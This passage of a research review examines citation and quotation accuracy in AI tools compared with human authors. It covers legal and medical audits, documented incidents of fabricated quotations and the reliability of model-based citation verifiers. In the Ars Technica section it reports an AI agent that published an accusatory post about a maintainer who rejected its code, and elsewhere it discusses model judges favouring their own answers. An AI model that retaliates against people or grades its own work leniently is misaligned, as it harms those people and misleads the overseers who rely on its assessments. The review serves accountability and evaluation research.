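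Other evidence suggests that the problem persists. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that don't support the stated principle. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings by someone who had admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently, with GPT-5.1 doing worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

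### Doctors as a check on an automated judge

In medicine, the best-known study used doctors to validate a model that then did most of the judging. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, describe a system named SourceCheckup. It works in four steps:

1. A model writes a medical question from a reference document.
2. The model under test answers the question and gives its sources.
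3. Another model splits the answer into separate statements.
4. A judge model compares each statement with the sources and decides whether they support it.

Doctors checked the steps of the automated evaluation in the 2024 preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* One doctor found that all 100 sampled questions could be answered from their documents. The step that splits answers into separate statements produced 330 statements from 72 answers and missed six. On 284 pairs of statements and sources, the automated judge agreed with the doctors' consensus 88.0% of the time, while two doctors agreed with each other 85.2% of the time on average.

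The preprint concludes that the judge performs as well as experts, but it compares the judge's agreement with a consensus of doctors to the agreement between pairs of doctors. A consensus is more reliable than any one doctor, so it is easier to agree with. If each doctor erred independently, at the rate that would produce 85.2% agreement between pairs, another doctor would agree with the majority view of three colleagues about 90% of the time. The judge was therefore close to an individual doctor's standard, perhaps slightly below it.

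According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, the first round covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs, and most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources. Web search did not remove the problem. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a later paper on health misinformation, summarises SourceCheckup as finding that working links did not ensure fully supported answers, even from models that retrieve documents. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, so the results describe older systems. The 2026 audits by Jeong and by Agnoli and colleagues found unsupported medical claims in newer systems, though they also relied mainly on model judges.

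### From statements to whole answers

SourceCheckup's answers had between four and five statements each (330 ÷ 72 = 4.6). As in FACTS Grounding, one unsupported statement makes the whole answer faulty, so a small error rate per statement becomes a large one per answer. These figures assume that errors are independent of each other:

| Unsupported statements (%) | Faulty answers, 5 statements each (%) | Faulty answers, 20 statements each (%) |
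|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 18 |
| 5 | 23 | 64 |
| 10 | 41 | 88 |

Real errors are not fully independent. In Xu and colleagues' audit of Google's AI Overviews, 11.0% of claims were unsupported, and overviews averaged about 13 claims. If errors were independent, 78% of overviews would have had at least one unsupported claim, but the audit found 58%. Unsupported claims probably cluster in some overviews. Overviews also vary in length, and short ones are more likely to have no errors. The table is therefore a rough guide and can overstate the share of faulty answers.

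### How often human authors misreport their sources

Researchers have checked citations in medical journals since the 1980s. They call any claim credited to a source a "quotation", whether or not it has quotation marks. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 such studies, which had examined 32,074 quotations published between 1984 and 2022.

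| Type of error | Share of quotations (%) | 95% confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 16.9 | 14.1–20.0 |
| Major | 8.0 | 6.4–10.0 |
| Minor | 7.8 | 5.7–10.5 |
| Secondary | 5.3 | 3.3–8.5 |

A major error seriously misrepresents the source. One paper claimed that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A minor error doesn't invalidate the main claim, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A secondary error is citing a review for a finding from an earlier study. The three types don't add up to the total because not every study reported all three.

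Error rates varied widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas estimate that the total error rate in a new study could be anywhere from 5 to 46%. Human raters also disagree about some quotations, although their agreement was good in the seven studies that measured it.

The pooled data show no improvement in the error rate over four decades, but they don't prove it was constant. The confidence interval for the trend is wide enough to allow a fall from 17% to about 13%, or a rise to about 20%, in ten years.

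The same researchers' earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total error rate at 25.4%. The drop to 16.9% comes from counting differently. Many studies report the number of references they checked but not the number of quotations, and authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average. If raters find 20 errors among 100 references, the rate is 20% per reference but only about 13% per quotation (20 ÷ 156). The new review estimated the number of quotations when a study hadn't reported it. Applying this correction to the 28 older studies gives 17.0%.

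### What must match before comparing people with machines

The human error rate of 16.9% looks the same as the 17% for Lexis+ AI, but the two figures measure different things. Here they are alongside two audits of AI citations from earlier sections:

| Study | Unit | What counts as an error | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas | Quotation by a human author | Major, minor or secondary error | 16.9 |
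| Baethge and Jergas | Quotation by a human author | Major error | 8.0 |
| Jeong | Citation by a model | The paper does not support the claim | 10.6 or 15.9, depending on the judge |
| Onweller and colleagues | Citation by a leading model | The page does not support the whole claim | 23–61 |
| Magesh and colleagues | Whole answer | A false or misgrounded claim | 17–33 |

Counting errors per answer instead of per quotation can reverse a comparison. If human authors wrote short answers with five quotations each and made errors independently at the rates above, 60% of the answers would have at least one error and 34% would have a major one. By that measure, Westlaw's 33% would be about as good as the medical literature. Westlaw could look better or worse depending on how many citations its answers actually contain.

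The comparison depends just as much on the severity scale, and none of these studies applied one scale to both models and people. Jeong's audit is most comparable to the human rate for major errors, because both count citations whose source fails to support the claim. By that measure, the models did somewhat worse than people, at 10.6 or 15.9% against 8.0%. The gap for lesser faults is far too large to accept without question. One of Jeong's judges rated 46.7% of citations as only partial support, while human raters found minor errors in 7.8% of quotations. The models may overstate their sources much more often than people do, but a judge that marks every missing detail would produce the same gap.

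The claims also differ in difficulty. People who write medical papers choose what to claim, usually know their field, and can cite a familiar paper for an uncontroversial point. Reviewers and editors then have a chance to catch mistakes. Jeong's models had to answer unsolved research questions, and Magesh and colleagues chose areas where the law was changing or courts disagreed. Specialists working on those questions without an editor might well have an error rate above 8%.

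A fair test would give experts and an AI agent the same questions and databases, and a stated time limit. Raters who didn't know who wrote each answer would then check every cited claim against the full source and grade errors on one severity scale. The experts would need to write new answers without AI, because the existing studies cover quotations published up to 2022, and later journal articles may include AI-generated text.

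In law, the closest comparison came in July 2025, when the company Vals AI tested lawyers and several AI tools on the same research questions. It scored the answers on accuracy, citation support and ease of understanding. The AI tools were more accurate than the lawyers, and the specialised legal tools cited sources better than ChatGPT, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were absent, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so the test can't show whether a lawyer would misreport fewer cases than the tools that Magesh and colleagues examined.

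## Reported cases of misquotation

Audits count errors but seldom trace how an AI tool's error got past the people who checked the draft and into print. Corrections, court orders and public statements sometimes provide that history. They can establish what the source said, what appeared instead, who noticed and what followed. The cause is harder to establish because often the only account of it comes from the person who made the mistake.

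### Ars Technica

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used Python charting library, rejected a code change from an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent. A post accusing him of "gatekeeping" then went up on the agent's website. Shambaugh wrote about the episode on his blog, and the technology site Ars Technica covered it on 13 February.

The Ars Technica article attributed this sentence to Shambaugh: "AI agents can research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale." He replied in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had never written it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives a second example, a warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace", which isn't in his blog either. His real style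 is blunter. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quotes him as writing, "Smear campaigns work. Living a life above reproach will not defend you."

Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* of 15 February 2026 confirmed that an AI tool had generated the false quotations. *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* points out that the note did not explain how they got into the article.

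Shambaugh guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool to fetch quotations from his blog, which blocks AI scrapers, and that the tool had made some up when it couldn't open the page. Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, gave a different account, quoted in TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026). He said he was working in bed with a fever and tried an experimental tool, based on Claude Code, to extract "relevant verbatim source material" from the post. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words".

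Edwards's account is better evidence than Shambaugh's guess because Edwards was there, though it is still one person's recollection. It doesn't explain why ChatGPT produced quotations, since a question about why a tool refused a text wouldn't normally lead to any. Either Edwards asked for more than that, or ChatGPT produced them without being asked.

The difference affects the remedy. A clear warning that the fetch had failed might have prevented the error if the tool never reached the page, but it would have changed nothing if ChatGPT had the whole post in its prompt. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* merged the two explanations, reporting that the Claude tool failed because Shambaugh's blog blocks AI crawlers, a claim neither man had made.

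Under either explanation, Edwards could have caught the error by comparing the quotations with the blog post, which was public and not especially long. He acknowledged that he hadn't done so, and said his co-author, Kyle Orland, had no part in the error. If anyone edited the article, they also didn't make the comparison, or didn't make it properly. Shambaugh caught the mistake because he knew what he had written. Ars hadn't contacted him before publishing.

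404 Media reports that the site withdrew the article that same Friday, while TheWrap says it did so two days later. A reader's comment under Shambaugh's post quotes an Ars staff member announcing the withdrawal on Friday afternoon, so TheWrap probably mistook the date of the editor's note for the date of the removal. The site apologised to Shambaugh and to its readers. At the end of the month, Harrison Dupré reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards had lost his job. Ars would say only that it had completed its review and taken "the appropriate internal steps". It also promised readers a guide to how it uses AI.

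### The Future of Truth

In May 2026, five days after the publication of Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and the idea of truth, a *New York Times* reporter called him. The reporter wanted the source of a remark attributed to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American defence research agency. The *Times* ran the story on its front page two days later. According to Scientific American, the newspaper reported that Rosenbaum had acknowledged more than half a dozen fabricated or misattributed quotations. By October, he had counted 26 that "didn't hold up under scrutiny" (Rosenbaum, 2026, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*).

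The book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and the editors and proofreaders challenged citations. Rosenbaum used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgements. He writes that the early errors were easy to catch because they appeared as dead links, false identifiers or quotations with no source, while the errors that remained "read cleanly".

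He also believes that AI tools "fixed" some quotations during the editing. This is unproven but plausible, because Laban and colleagues found that models damaged documents when editing them repeatedly. If he is right, a quotation could have been accurate when an editor checked it and wrong by the time the book went to the printer, so someone has to compare quotations with their sources after the last edit.

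It would help to know how many of the 26 quotations were real words that a tool had altered, how many were real words credited to the wrong person, and how many were invented. Even the individual examples are hard to classify. One quotation was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who, Rosenbaum writes, "never said it". But he adds that the new edition quotes her correctly, so the false quotation may have been based on a real remark. The DARPA researcher is anonymous, so there is no named speaker to ask.

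In the article itself, Rosenbaum still turned to ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth, and printed its answer as a quotation. The quotation may well give ChatGPT's exact words, but it isn't evidence of the company's position.

The *Times* has had a similar problem. According to its correction, which Willison reproduces in part, a remark attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, was an AI-generated summary of his views. Tobitt (2026) lists the case in *AI journalism mistakes*, a running record of such errors for the trade publication Press Gazette. It is harder to check than the Ars case, where Edwards had a single blog post to compare his quotations with. A summary of a politician's views has no original sentence behind it, so a checker could search through speeches for hours without being sure that the sentence doesn't exist. It is quicker to ask the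 reporter when and where Poilievre said it, and to take the quotation out if there is no answer.

### Real judgments, invented words

Court filings give the clearest examples because the source is a public document and a judge has usually compared the filing with it. In *An v. Archblock*, a petitioner cited a real Delaware case, *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*, and attributed this sentence to it: "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery." (Discovery is the stage at which the parties have to hand over evidence.) The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) found that the sentence isn't in *Deutsch*, which concerned a request for an arrest warrant, and that no other case seemed to contain it either.

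The same court dealt with another case in 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. According to Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January, and five days later the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and made-up statements of law. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted that he had used generative AI to revise the text, and filed a corrected version.

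The correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions. The brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries, such as company directors, "almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve". *Perconti* is a real case, but it is about using a company's money for personal benefit and contains no such idea. In another letter, the lawyer insisted that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

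Removing the quotation marks turned a false quotation into a misrepresented case. If anything, it made the error harder to find, because software can search an opinion for quoted words but can't check a summary that way. Other lawyers have made similar edits. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case from December 2025, lawyers removed the fake cases from a filing but left the statements of law. The court called this a cover-up, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data.

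*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the false quotations in the Delaware brief passed review and reached the court. Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was testing Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm hadn't approved for general use. He used it to help draft and condense arguments. A junior lawyer and a paralegal checked the citations, and Rollo filed the brief without reading the cited cases himself. The firm had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had taken training in AI ethics.

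Reading a draft carefully is no substitute for opening the cases it cites. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) recorded that one lawyer received his colleagues' drafts on the day they were due and read them from beginning to end. None of the quotations or citations caught his attention, so he didn't check them. Rosenbaum's editors had the same difficulty. A false quotation usually fits the argument around it because the model wrote it to fit, so a reader who is following the argument has no reason to stop and check it.

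The lawyers in Delaware complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with them before telling the court. Will answered that there is "nothing to negotiate" when a lawyer submits false citations. On 13 November, according to Brinsa, she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally. She spared the firm because of its policy and training. Rollo's clients had already won the underlying dispute in February, but the proceedings over the brief went on for another nine months.

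### What the court database counts

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI tool made up. It also includes a few in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The list had 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

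Each entry in the database can record fabricated authorities, misrepresentations of real ones and false quotations. According to Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, the false quotations include inaccurate wording, wrong attributions and quotations that appear nowhere, so the database doesn't separate altered quotations from invented ones any better than Rosenbaum's total does.

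The 2,334 cases can't simply be divided among the three types, because one filing may contain all of them. These entries show the errors recorded in citations of case law:

| Case | Fabricated | False quotations | Misrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| *LaRoche v. Sterett* (Vermont, 2025) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Matter of Matos* (New York, 2025) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

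False quotations appear in two of these three cases but account for only two of the 22 errors, so ranking error types by number of cases could give quite a different order from ranking them by number of errors. An analysis in Social Science Space of incidents up to mid-December 2025 found that fabricated citations were the most frequent type, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also common.

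That order probably reflects, in part, how easy each error is to prove. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recommends checking for fake citations with a free lookup tool, which quickly shows whether a case exists. For a real case that doesn't support the point, she recommends reading the case carefully. An opposing lawyer who spends ten minutes checking will find a fake citation but may well miss a misrepresented case. Still, judges do punish misrepresentation on its own. Charlotin records that the lawyer in *Matter of Matos* received a public censure for three misrepresented cases, with no fabricated cases involved.

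The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, and he may be right. But counts for recent quarters tend to be low at first because decisions take time to reach the list. Earlier in the year, he told Scientific American that the numbers had levelled off at 350 to 400 a quarter, and the counts for the first two quarters are now above that range.

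A fall in detected errors could also mean that the remaining ones are harder to detect. Hicks cites tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. Those decisions exist, so a citation lookup would not flag them.

The database also often doesn't identify which AI system produced the error. Vaquill AI downloaded it in October and counted 587 American entries that involved a lawyer. In 466 of them, or 79%, the field for the tool read "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT was the tool named most often, but products sold to lawyers appeared in 30 to 40 entries. It is usually impossible to tell whether the lawyer had used a research agent that misread a real case, which is a failure to report a source, or a chatbot that answered from its training without opening a source at all, which is not.

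### Why cases give no error rate

One documented case can prove that a false quotation can get past a co-author, five rounds of editing or a cite check. A researcher can't work out how often this happens from case reports alone, because they don't give the number of quotations people took from AI tools in the same period or the number of false ones that nobody noticed.

Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one quarter, 2% of them misquote a case, and judges notice 25% of those. The database gains 500 entries. In the next quarter, lawyers file the same number of briefs, but the tools have improved and only 1% misquote a case. Judges have also become more alert and notice 50% of those. The database gains another 500 entries, although the error rate has halved. If judges had become less alert instead, the count would have exaggerated the improvement.

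Dividing Rosenbaum's 26 bad quotations by his book's 400 or so citations gives 6.5%, but the true share of bad quotations could be much higher because many of the citations don't involve a quotation. The broadcasters' figure of 12% for AI assistants is a better guide because the journalists checked the good quotations too, but it covers answers that no editor had seen.

The errors that come to light are also a biased sample, because a misquotation is more likely to be caught when someone has a reason to check it. Shambaugh read an article about himself, and the defendants in Delaware had lawyers whose job was to attack the brief. A false quotation from a long-dead author, or from a report that nobody has a reason to reopen, has no such reader. Misquotations by a reporter who covers AI or in a book about truth are also more newsworthy than one in a planning document, so these two cases don't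 show that people who write about AI are especially careless.

People's explanations for these errors need to be treated with more caution than the errors themselves. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed a document with fabricated quotations and then told the court that he had submitted a draft by mistake, without disclosing that the errors came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour. Nothing suggests that Edwards or Rosenbaum was dishonest, but an honest person can also misremember which tool produced which sentence, particularly months later or while ill with a fever.

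A publisher's assurance that an error was a one-off deserves limited weight. Two days after false quotations appeared in Ars Technica, the publication had reviewed its recent work and called them "an isolated incident." That may be true, but two days was probably too short to check every quotation in its recent articles against the original.

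## How reliable the checkers are

Most of the failure rates in the audits come from a verifier, usually a language model, that judged thousands of citations no person read. An agent's measured failure rate will be too high if the verifier rejects good citations and too low if it accepts bad ones. Several research teams have compared verifiers with human judges, and a few have also tested the human judges.

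### Three steps and their errors

Most verifiers split a report into claims, look for passages about each claim in the cited pages, and judge whether the passages support it.

Splitting text into claims loses facts. Xu and colleagues had two annotators check 1,379 claims that their model had extracted from 100 of Google's AI Overviews. Only 24 claims were faulty, but the model had left out 273 facts, about a sixth of the total. A verifier never checks a fact that the splitter drops. Splitting can also remove context. For example, "The difference was 0.8 mmHg" is true of Trial A at one year but false at 12 weeks. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) therefore instructs its verifier to compare dates and quantifiers with the original claim.

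The next step requires the whole page. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that reading only the start of a passage makes the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher than it is. Paywalls have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues had only the visible part of 262 paywalled pages, typically the headline and opening paragraphs, so a claim taken from further down could fail the check.

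Pages can also change after a system reads them. Agnoli and colleagues tried up to six ways of fetching each page cited in the overviews. The last was an archived copy, which may differ from the version Google used. They still couldn't read 11.7% of the pages. Hirsch and colleagues avoided the problem by using the copies saved in each system's log. This is the right way to check what an agent did with its sources, but a reader who clicks the link later may find a rewritten page.

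A long page may not fit into the verifier, so the software splits it into overlapping windows. HallOumi, the verifier that Agnoli and colleagues used, processes 1,600 tokens at a time and passes a sentence if it rates support as at least 50% likely in any window. Suppose a paper on Trial A gives the number of participants on page 2 and the one-year result on page 9. The sentence "Among 412 adults, the difference at one year was 0.8 mmHg" could fail if no window contains both passages, although the paper supports all of it. Checking more windows also makes a false claim more likely to pass. If a verifier wrongly accepts one window in 100, and its errors are independent, a false claim checked against 50 windows has a 39% chance of passing (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

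Searching for shared words helps find a passage but is a poor way to tell whether it supports a claim. In tests by Goo and colleagues, a standard word-matching method ranked the right passage first 69% of the time. But passages that refuted a claim shared nearly as many words with it as passages that supported it.

The last step needs a rule for partial evidence. The verifier in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* can label a claim supported only if the passages together establish all of it. If a passage contradicts any part, the verifier labels the whole claim refuted. A measurement for another year doesn't refute a claim about this year, but may leave it unresolved.

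### One set of citations, several failure rates

Goo and colleagues tested five verifiers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had labelled. Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.

| Verifier | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check attribution | 90 | 54 |
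| The checker built into OpenScholar, a research agent | 50 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 92 |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 30 | 96 |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another | 25 | 97 |

AttrScore accepted most of the good citations but also nearly half of the bad ones. DeBERTa rejected almost every bad citation, along with three-quarters of the good ones.

The researchers then ran three of the verifiers on the same 300 citations written by research agents. AttrScore flagged 4% as unsupported, GPT-4o 7% and DeBERTa 18%. Switching from DeBERTa to AttrScore could therefore cut an agent's reported failure rate by three-quarters, even if the agent stayed the same. The verifiers also flagged different citations. The published percentages imply that AttrScore flagged 13 and GPT-4o flagged 20, with only five in common. Nobody labelled these 300 citations by hand,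 so we can't tell from the comparison which verifier was right. Because the results vary so much by verifier, two papers' failure rates are comparable only if both used the same verifier in the same way.

### Cohen's kappa

AttrScore and GPT-4o agreed on 92.3% of those 300 citations. That sounds impressive, but both accepted nearly everything, so they would have agreed on most citations even if each had picked the ones to flag at random. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

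kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. AttrScore accepted 95.7% of the citations and GPT-4o accepted 93.3%. By chance, they would both accept a citation 0.957 × 0.933 of the time and both flag it 0.043 × 0.067 of the time, for a total agreement rate of 0.896. Their actual agreement rate was 0.923, so kappa is (0.923 − 0.896) ÷ (1 − 0.896), or about 0.26.

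A handful of disagreements can lower kappa sharply when one label is very common, because chance agreement is then high. Goo and colleagues therefore also report agreement on the flagged citations alone, which was poor for every pair of verifiers.

### Why 98, 81 and 76% are not a ranking

Three of the audits and traces described earlier tested their verifiers against people:

| Study | Sample | Possible labels | Human judges | Match (%) | Kappa |
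|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 100 claims, 20 per label | 5 | Two, who then settled their differences | 98 | 0.98 (calculated here from the sample) |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 100 statements | 2 | One per statement | 81 | 0.61 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | 50 sentences | 6 | Two, with a third to settle disputes | 76 | 0.62 |

The 76% is about as good as the 81% after adjusting for chance, because two judges are more likely to agree by luck when choosing between "supported" and "not supported" than when choosing among six labels. Hirsch and colleagues' method also came fairly close to the agreement between their human annotators, who had a kappa of 0.71 before the third person got involved. But all 50 sentences came from AI-Q, so the test doesn't directly measure the verifier's accuracy on the other two systems.

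The 98% is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues sampled 20 claims for each of the verifier's five labels, although 84.6% of all claims in the audit were labeled as directly supported. Equal samples ensure that rare labels get checked, but they change the score. When the results were weighted by how common each label was, accuracy was 95.6%, and kappa would be roughly 0.86.

Their annotators also worked from the references the verifier had matched to each claim. This tests the verifier's judgement but hardly tests its search, because the annotators wouldn't see a passage that the verifier had missed on another page.

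The verifier made two errors, one in each of the two "supported" groups, and both overstated the support for a claim. If 5% of the claims in those groups lacked support, the audit's rate of unsupported claims would rise from 11.0% to about 15.5%. The increase could be smaller, since an error may only mean that the verifier mistook vaguer support for direct support. It could also be larger, because one error in 20 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 25%.

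How reliable a checker appears also depends on which person it is compared with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three model judges matched one annotator on 90 to 95% of 101 claims and a second annotator on 80 to 90% of 102 different claims. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because the model was stricter about overstatement. The two annotators agreed on 88% of the 49 claims they both labelled.

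Other validations look better. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 between GPT-4o mini and the majority view of three annotators on five tasks that involved classifying citation problems. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a model that judged citations in Chinese legal reports had a kappa of 0.82 with an expert. Kappa rose to 0.87 when the researchers compared numerical scores instead of labels, partly because "minor omission" and "consistent" earn the same score. The higher figure therefore doesn't count disagreements about whether there was a minor omission, which matter to a reader worried about selective quotation.

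### Correcting a rate for the verifier's errors

If a verifier's error rates are known, a researcher can estimate what the failure rate would have been with human judges. Agnoli and colleagues did this for HallOumi, using the 100 statements that people had also judged:

| | HallOumi: supported | HallOumi: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: supported | 51 | 16 | 67 |
| Humans: not supported | 3 | 30 | 33 |
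| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

HallOumi accepted 51 of the 67 statements that people accepted (a sensitivity of 76.1%) and rejected 30 of the 33 that people rejected (a specificity of 90.9%). It was too strict, since 16 of its 19 disagreements with people were over statements that it rejected and they accepted.

Let p be the true share of supported statements in the whole audit. HallOumi will accept 76.1% of those, and will also wrongly accept 9.1% of the others. The share it accepts is therefore 0.761p + 0.091(1 − p). In the audit, that share was 47.1%. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

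p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

p = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 ÷ 0.670 = 56.7%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 45.3 to 68.6%, so the pages may have supported fewer than half of the checkable statements or more than two-thirds. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small number of statements that people labelled by hand. The uncorrected rate, which is based on 12,175 statements, has an interval only about two percentage points wide. If HallOumi had accepted two more of the 33 statements that people rejected, the corrected estimate would have been 52.4%. Labelling a few hundred more statements by hand would narrow the range far more than checking thousands more with HallOumi.

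The correction also assumes the human labels are correct. Only one person judged each statement, so Agnoli and colleagues can't say how often a second person would have disagreed.

The correction also assumes that the verifier makes errors at the same rate in the audit as in the validation sample. This assumption fails badly in the figures from Goo and colleagues. DeBERTa accepted 82.3% of the 300 citations from research agents. Applying its sensitivity and specificity from the labelled scientific claims gives (0.823 + 0.972 − 1) ÷ (0.248 + 0.972 − 1), or about 360% of citations supported. That is impossible, so DeBERTa's error rates must have been quite different on the two kinds of text. The assumption is safer for Agnoli and colleagues because they took their 100 statements from the overviews they were auditing.

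A threshold can fail in a new setting for the same reason. Goo and colleagues set AttrScore's threshold to catch 90% of wrong citations that pointed to irrelevant passages from the same paper. At that threshold, it caught only 37% of citations to passages that were on the right topic but didn't support the claim. Raising the threshold enough to catch 90% of these would have flagged about 46% of all the agents' citations. Research agents' errors are much more like the second kind, so a verifier validated on easier errors like the first may miss most of them.

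### Small verifiers

Checking every citation in a long report with a leading model is expensive, so developers would like to use smaller ones. On the 208 labelled claims, AttrScore, which has three billion parameters, did as well as GPT-4o. Given a supported claim and an unsupported one, AttrScore scored the supported claim higher 88% of the time and GPT-4o did so 87% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. But GPT-4o is an old model, so this doesn't show that a small model can match today's best.

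Small verifiers do worse on tasks they weren't trained for. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports that MiniCheck, a widely used verifier with seven billion parameters, does poorly on claims that need several steps of reasoning. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a system that looks for factual errors in peer reviews of scientific papers. The system scored 63.0 on the same kind of measure with its usual verifier but 54.0 with MiniCheck, barely better than guessing. MiniCheck scored 59.5 when it compared each whole review comment with the paper. Part of the failure is that the system breaks comments into premises and questions, and MiniCheck can't take questions as input.

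*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight newer models as citation verifiers and found that some cheap ones were among the best. Six models had first labelled the citations, and a person decided the 378 cases in which they disagreed. On those cases, the labelling models matched the person's verdict on factual support between 43% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini did best of the eight verifiers on the disputed cases, although Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the full set.

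The undisputed labels call for some caution. Where the six models agreed, their verdict counted as the correct answer, so a verifier that made the same mistakes would be marked correct.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Goo and colleagues list self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own output, among the known faults of model judges, citing a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. Google's researchers also found self-preference in the first version of FACTS Grounding.

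In Jeong's audit of biomedical citations, GLM-5.1 was a stricter judge than Claude overall, but it judged its own citations more leniently than Claude did. This is also consistent with self-preference, though the difference was only about eight citations out of 97, so it could easily be chance.

There is less evidence that judges favour other models from the same company. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, the two verifiers that agreed most were GPT-OSS-120B, from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google. This is weak evidence against the idea that models from the same company judge very similarly, but it doesn't measure whether they are lenient towards each other's work. A direct test would have models from several companies judge one another's citations, with human labels to show which verdicts were wrong.

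### When the experts are wrong

Validating a checker against human labels works only if the labels are right. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this with doctoral students who had published in the fields they were checking. Each student proposed research questions, and three deep research agents wrote reports on those questions. The students judged a sample of claims from the reports they felt most confident about.

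The researchers hid 143 test claims among these, knowing in advance whether each was correct. They made 120 of them false by altering real sentences, for example by reversing cause and effect, merging separate facts or dropping a qualification. The other 23 were narrow claims that their cited sources clearly supported. The students' pay depended partly on passing this hidden test. They judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly when they had no AI verdicts to consult.

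The students missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors. Their score of 60.8% represents 87 correct answers. If they got all 23 true claims right, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, and if they got none of the true claims right, they caught 87. Because most of the hidden claims were false, rejecting every claim would have scored 84%.

This was harder than checking a citation, because the students had to judge each claim against the whole scientific literature, which can take hours, rather than against one page. The 60.8% is a reason to doubt any benchmark that treats a single expert's verdict on a difficult claim as final, but it is not an estimate of how often people misjudge a claim with the source in front of them.

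### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues propose to let the labels change, using a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

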